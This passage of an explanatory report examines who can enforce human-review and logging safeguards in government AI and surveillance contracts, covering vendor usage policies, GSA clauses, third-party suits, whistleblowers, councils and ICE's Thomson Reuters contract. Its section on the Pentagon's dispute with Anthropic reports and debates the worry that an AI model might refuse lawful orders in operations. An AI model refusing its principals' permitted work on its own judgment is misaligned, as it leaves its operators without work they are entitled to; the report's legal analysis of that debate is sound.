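The duty covers violations of GSA's clause, which mostly concerns data. If an agency adds its own human-review term elsewhere in the contract, a breach of that term does not start the 72 hours unless the agency specifies that it does. The vendor is also the first to judge whether a violation is material, and has an interest in deciding that it isn't.

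### When the agency breaks the safeguard

If ICE skips a review step it promised to carry out, only ICE can use the remedies in the table above. The vendor has no loss to claim for, and skipped reviews may increase its sales by making the tool look faster.

The vendor can't easily refuse service either, because the standard terms require a contractor to "proceed diligently" with its work while a dispute is pending. A company that cut off access because officers were skipping reviews could be in default.

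The specimen review clause avoids this problem by making the safeguard part of the product. When the software holds an unreviewed match, the vendor is performing its contract. The agency can remove the hold only by signing an amendment, which an auditor can find. The clause works only for steps that software can detect, so it still depends on the agency whether a reviewer thinks about the match.

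### Limits in vendors' own terms

A vendor can also forbid certain uses in the policies that customers accept. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including migration and law enforcement, without human review. They also forbid live biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, and the use of profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

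Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bars customers from using its models for parole or sentencing decisions, predictive policing, or tracking people's location without consent, including through face recognition. It also bars law-enforcement uses that violate civil liberties. The company has negotiated different terms with some government customers.

Clearview's code of conduct comes closest to requiring corroboration. Users may not rely on the app alone to establish someone's identity or use its results as evidence in court. A detective who arrested someone on a Clearview match alone would break the code, but one who also had a witness pick the suspect from a line-up could argue that there were two sources.

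OpenAI's rule on human review is similarly easy to meet formally. The UK Home Office's asylum summariser runs on an OpenAI model, and a caseworker makes the decision, but the caseworker might read only the summary and still count as the human reviewer.

Vendors seldom know enough to enforce these rules. They can see logins and searches, but not the police file that shows what other evidence an officer had. When they find a breach, they have to decide whether to cut off a paying customer.

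Microsoft enforced its terms against a government customer in September 2025. It disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company acted only after journalists had found the breach, and the customer could move its data elsewhere.

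### Which terms prevail

GSA's clause generally overrides a vendor's conflicting policies, terms of service and click-through agreements. The March draft would also have overridden commercial licence terms, as LexBlog pointed out. The rule protects buyers from hidden conditions, such as a click-through term that lets the vendor reuse their data, but it can also override a vendor's limits on surveillance.

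Whether a vendor's own limits on use bind the government depends on what the rest of the contract allows. If the contract lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, that term conflicts with a vendor's ban on predictive policing and overrides it. If the contract doesn't address permitted uses, the vendor can argue that nothing conflicts with its ban, so the ban still applies. A vendor that wants a limit to hold should therefore have the contracting officer agree to it in the signed contract.

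The clause covers language models, so it can override OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. It does not cover ordinary face-search products, so Clearview's rule against relying on a single source still applies.

Contracts not covered by the clause have a different order of priority. In the 2023 standard terms, the schedule of supplies and services comes first, software licences fourth and the specification last. If an agency puts its review requirements in an attached specification, a conflicting term in the vendor's licence could override them, so the agency should put them in the schedule. The standard terms also strike out any click-through condition that would illegally commit the government to cover the vendor's losses, but they do not affect the vendor's ordinary limits on use.

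### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that insists on its limits can lose much more than one contract. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and the company refused.

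On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reported that the government had also ordered all federal agencies, including civilian ones, to stop using the company's technology.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company. She found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model.

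The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September in a case about the department's powers under a 2018 procurement security law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), two of the three judges held that the evidence supported the department's fear that Claude might fail it in military operations, because of the model's built-in limits and the open contract dispute. They rejected the company's free speech and due process claims. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its restrictions in an "honest and upfront" way does not pose the kind of risk the law covers.

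On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors". The company also says the department skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that day that it would probably do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling was still in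 effect when the appeals court ruled.

The department has a serious argument about reliability. A commander can't rely on a tool that might refuse a lawful order, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how the armed forces fight. The department can respond to that concern by no longer buying Claude. Excluding Claude from contractors' systems goes further, although a contractor's system that depended on it could bring the same risk back into the department. Henderson argues that Congress wrote the law for hidden dangers, and that Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

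The dispute matters for immigration and police technology because the 2018 law gives similar powers to the heads of other agencies, including DHS. A vendor that wanted to forbid ICE from arresting people on an AI lead alone would have to consider whether DHS might reject its terms and also exclude its products. The ruling doesn't settle whether DHS could do this, since DHS would need its own evidence of a security risk. But a cautious company may drop the limit to avoid the risk of exclusion.

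### Why the affected person can rarely sue on the contract

A woman wrongly arrested after a face match is not a party to the contract for the software. Under US law, an outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give that person a legal right under it, which makes the person an intended third-party beneficiary. Someone who would merely benefit if the parties kept their promises is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue to enforce it.

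The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly to government contracts in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Drug companies had signed agreements with the federal health department that capped the prices they charged certain clinics. Santa Clara County, which ran some of those clinics, sued the companies as a beneficiary of the agreements, alleging that they had overcharged it. The county seemed a strong candidate for beneficiary status because the scheme was meant to lower prices for clinics like its own.

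The Court ruled against the county unanimously. Congress had set the price caps by statute and had not let clinics sue over them. The agreements were not negotiated and only recorded the companies' consent to the statutory terms, so suing on the contract would in substance have been suing on the statute. The Court also thought that thousands of separate lawsuits would undermine the health department's control of a single national scheme.

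That reasoning makes it harder to sue over a clause copied from OMB's memorandums. Such memorandums are instructions to agencies, and they usually include a disclaimer that they create no right enforceable in court against the United States. A judge could decide that an agency and a vendor that repeated the instructions in a contract did not intend to create such a right either. A safeguard that the agency and vendor negotiated themselves would avoid part of *Astra*'s reasoning, but the person suing would still have to prove that they intended her to be able to enforce it.

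The agency and the vendor can settle the question by writing into the contract that people outside it may enforce its terms. They seldom have reason to, because the vendor would charge more for the added risk and the agency would be open to legal challenges from more people.

A legislature can instead give people the right to sue. A 2020 California law, AB 3228, requires private detention companies to meet the standards of care in their own contracts, and lets people sue if a company injures them through wrongful conduct that violates those standards. A similar law for AI could let someone sue a vendor that failed to keep a promised log. If the vendor worked for a federal agency, it would probably argue that a state cannot regulate federal operations.

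English law has a more generous default rule. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend this. Many commercial contracts exclude the Act in a single sentence, so a buyer who wants outsiders to keep this right has to remove that sentence.

### Claims that do not depend on the contract

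A person who can't enforce the contract can sometimes sue under the Constitution instead. In 2009 a San Francisco police plate reader misread one digit of the plate on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus and matched it to a stolen grey GMC truck. The officers with the reader radioed the match, and the sergeant who stopped her assumed they had confirmed it. Nobody compared her plate with the alert before police handcuffed her at gunpoint.

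A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop of Green unconstitutional, and the city later paid her $495,000. The police already had a practice of checking a plate by eye before acting on an alert. Green did not have to prove that this practice gave her any rights, because she claimed that the sergeant lacked reasonable grounds to stop her and used the missing check as evidence.

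Green could sue because city police work for local government. Federal officers are much harder to sue for damages. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow a constitutional damages claim against a Border Patrol agent and left courts almost no room to recognize new ones. People can still seek money from the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers false arrest by federal law enforcement officers. Any payment comes from public funds, not from the officer or the vendor.

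A court order to change a practice is often more useful than money, but it is difficult to get. Someone seeking one usually has to show that officers are likely to do the same thing to them again. In *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022), the Supreme Court also held that lower courts cannot issue class-wide orders restraining how the government carries out certain detention and removal laws.

Administrative law is another route, because courts can require an agency to follow its own rules when those rules protect individuals. The principle comes from *Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, a 1954 deportation case. In 2018 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., applied it in *Damus v. Nielsen* and ordered five ICE field offices to follow an ICE directive that called for individual decisions on whether to release asylum seekers. Someone arrested on an AI match alone could cite the DHS ban on sole reliance in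 the same way. The government would reply that the DHS directive is only for managing its staff, and DHS's power to waive the ban would support that argument.

A settlement can give affected people terms they can enforce themselves, much as a party to a contract can. When ICE did not keep its promise to consider each person for release, the plaintiffs in the New York detention lawsuit returned to court, and the judge ruled against the agency. The court thus enforced a duty of human review, although the duty came from a settlement rather than a software contract. Detroit's settlement on face recognition can be enforced in the same way while the court supervises it. Both settlements needed plaintiffs who knew enough to sue and lawyers willing to check compliance for years.

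### Inspectors general and the GAO

Every large federal department has an inspector general, who can demand the department's internal records and audit how it uses its tools, but can only recommend changes, not order them. In September 2023 the DHS inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought phone-location data without following the department's privacy rules. The inspector general recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved privacy assessment. ICE refused, saying the data was important to its work, but announced a few months later that it had stopped.

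The Government Accountability Office can audit an agency for Congress and publish what it finds, but it cannot order a change. It also hears companies' challenges to the terms of a solicitation or the choice of a winner, and a timely challenge usually freezes the contract for up to 100 days. The challenger must be an actual or prospective bidder with a financial interest. A competing bidder could therefore object that the agency ignored a testing requirement when it compared offers, but a civil liberties group could not. The process also doesn't cover reviews that officers skip once they start using the software.

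### Whistleblowers and the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets private people sue a company on the government's behalf for knowingly making false claims for public money. The people who sue keep part of what the government recovers. A company found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim at 2025 rates.

Suppose a vendor bills an agency $100,000 a month for a review feature that it never built. After a year, the government has lost $1.2 million. Triple damages would be $3.6 million, and penalties for the twelve bills would add between $170,000 and $340,000. If the government joined the case, an employee who reported the false billing could receive 15% to 25% of the total, or about $570,000 to $990,000.

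An agency that knowingly tolerates a missing safeguard can weaken a whistleblower's case against the vendor under the Act. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. If the government paid in full while knowing about the violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The agency can reduce this risk by stating in the contract that payment depends on the safeguard, and then refusing to pay without it.

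The Act also cannot be used to punish an agency whose officers skip their reviews, because the officers have made no claim for money. Employees of both the agency and the contractor have some legal protection if they report wrongdoing. A contractor's employee can report a violation of law related to the contract to an inspector general, Congress or the contracting officer, and federal law forbids the company to retaliate.

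### Legislatures, councils and cancelled contracts

Elected bodies can refuse money, change the law or end a contract without proving a breach. Congress has lost some of its financial leverage over ICE because a 2025 budget law gave the agency about $75 billion to spend over several years. Members of the minority party can ask DHS for documents but generally cannot compel the department to provide them.

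City councils have been more active, especially over the licence-plate cameras of Flock Safety, a company whose customers can share their data across a national network:

- **Evanston, Illinois.** The city switched off its cameras and moved to end its contract in August 2025, after a state audit found that Flock had given CBP access to Illinois data in violation of state law. Flock put back cameras it had taken down, and the city sent it a cease-and-desist letter.
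- **Cambridge, Massachusetts.** The city ended its contract in December 2025 after Flock installed two cameras without its knowledge.
- **Mountain View, California.** The police chief switched off the cameras in February 2026 after learning that a nationwide search setting had let federal agencies into the city's data without its permission. The council then ended the contract.

In these cases cities enforced limits on who could see an AI product's data and where its cameras stood. The disputes weren't about whether an officer had checked an alert or had other evidence before a stop. Limits on data sharing are easier to enforce because a search log records which outside agency looked at a city's records, but not whether an officer compared a plate with the alert.

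Ending a contract may stop a violation, but the city also loses the tool. Denver tried a narrower remedy in October 2025, when its mayor announced a contract extension under which Flock would owe $100,000 if it shared the city's data with the federal government. Because the sum is fixed, the city would not have to prove how much harm the sharing did.

State law can also give residents a claim. California's 2015 license-plate-reader law lets a person harmed by a violation sue for at least $2,500. Officers can get around a local rule, however. San Francisco bans police use of face recognition, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked other agencies to run searches for them.

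### Regulators that can give orders

Britain's independent data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can issue binding orders to the Home Office, which is responsible for immigration. In March 2024 it served the Home Office with an enforcement notice over a pilot that had fitted GPS tags to up to 600 migrants. The regulator found that the department had not properly assessed how far constant tracking intruded on the migrants' privacy, and ordered it to improve its guidance and the information it gave people. The US Department of Homeland Security has a chief privacy officer, but that official works for the department, and no outside data-protection regulator can order ICE to change a tool.

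Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities will be able to order a non-compliant high-risk system off the market and fine its supplier up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A country could therefore exempt a police force from fines for ignoring a system's logs, even if it fines suppliers for leaving out the logging function. The regulator could still order the force to comply.

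### A specimen enforcement clause

A contract can't create an independent regulator, but it can make some of the existing remedies easier to use and bring outsiders in earlier:

> (a) The Agency shall not accept or pay for the System until it has tested the review, logging and notice features. (b) The Vendor shall report any failure of those features to the contracting officer and the Agency's inspector general within 72 hours of discovering it. (c) For each output that the System releases without the required review, the Vendor shall credit the Agency the sum stated in the schedule. (d) The Vendor does not breach this contract by withholding an output that has not passed the required review. (e) The Vendor shall report to the same officials every month the number of outputs that each reviewer confirmed in less than ten seconds. (f) A person who is arrested, detained or refused a benefit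 after the System produced an output about them may enforce the Vendor's duties to keep and explain the record of that output.

The sum in (c) must be a reasonable estimate of the agency's loss, because federal rules don't allow it to be a penalty. Paragraph (e) deals with the agency's own failures, which the vendor can observe but not correct. Ten seconds is too short for a proper comparison, so a high count of reviews that short would give the inspector general a reason to look further. Reviewers could avoid being counted by waiting eleven seconds, in which case the inspector general could ask for the full distribution of times.

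Paragraph (f) gives the affected person the express right that the county lacked in *Astra*. The right covers only records and explanations, which the vendor controls and can price. Making the vendor liable for the arrest would be harder to justify, since the vendor didn't make the arrest.

### ICE's contract with Thomson Reuters

ICE's $125 million contract with Thomson Reuters Special Services to monitor up to a million people shows who could act if the agency or the vendor ignored a safeguard. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) traces the project to a similar contract with the defence company CACI, which ran from September 2020 to March 2025 and cost about $106 million. In its market research for the new contract, ICE listed court records, social media posts, international travel, location data and property records among the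 information it wanted.

Suppose the contract required an ICE analyst to check every alert against the original record before officers acted on it. This safeguard could fail because Thomson Reuters delivered software that sent alerts straight to officers, or because ICE's analysts approved every alert without reading it, even though the company had built the review screen correctly.

| Who could act | If the software skips the review | If ICE's analysts skip it |
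|---|---|---|
| ICE's contracting officer | Can demand correction, withhold payment or terminate | Has no claim against the vendor |
| Thomson Reuters | Has to fix the software | Can complain, but risks default if it stops work |
| DHS's technology and AI officials | Can block the software's use | Can order compliance, or waive the department's rule |
| Inspector general and GAO | Can audit and recommend | Can audit and recommend |
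| Whistleblower | May have a False Claims Act case | Can report it, but has no false bill to sue over |
| Congress | Can ask questions, cut funds or change the law | The same |
| Person flagged | Probably cannot sue on the contract | May have a claim over an unlawful arrest |

ICE has the most options in the first case, but its bargaining position is mixed. It received only one offer, so terminating the contract could leave it without the service. But more than 50 companies had responded to its earlier request for information, and CACI had done similar work for over four years. ICE announced in July that it would negotiate only with Thomson Reuters, then withdrew that plan in August after feedback from industry, which suggests that competitors were following the contract. Changes to the requirements had left Thomson Reuters as the only contender, and any company that wanted to challenge those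 requirements had to do so before the deadline for offers.

GSA's 72-hour reporting duty would help ICE only if the contract included GSA's clause and a language model was a material part of the service. Otherwise ICE would have to find the fault itself or write its own reporting duty into the contract.

In the second case, the first check is internal to the department, where the chief AI officer can waive the directive that ICE has promised to apply to the contract. Wilkinson reports that the September revision also narrowed the chief privacy officer's role, from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring only that it complies with the established safeguards.

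Thomson Reuters has little reason to object on the affected person's behalf. ICE alone accounts for $61.1 million of its federal business, according to the spending records Wilkinson cites. The Anthropic ruling gives any vendor another reason to avoid disputing how an agency uses its product.

Outsiders would have trouble learning of a problem. When Wilkinson asked what safeguards would prevent misuse, DHS replied that it would not comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods". The details of the CACI contract became public after the contract had ended, through a public records request by Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group. A person flagged by the system might never hear of the alert. If officers had found any other ground for the arrest, a judge could uphold it without considering the alert that led to it.

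An ICE analyst who saw colleagues approving alerts without reading them would know about the failure long before a court did. The analyst could report it to the inspector general or to Congress. Federal law forbids ICE to retaliate, but the analyst would still be risking a career, and the report could lead only to a recommendation unless Congress or a court took it further.
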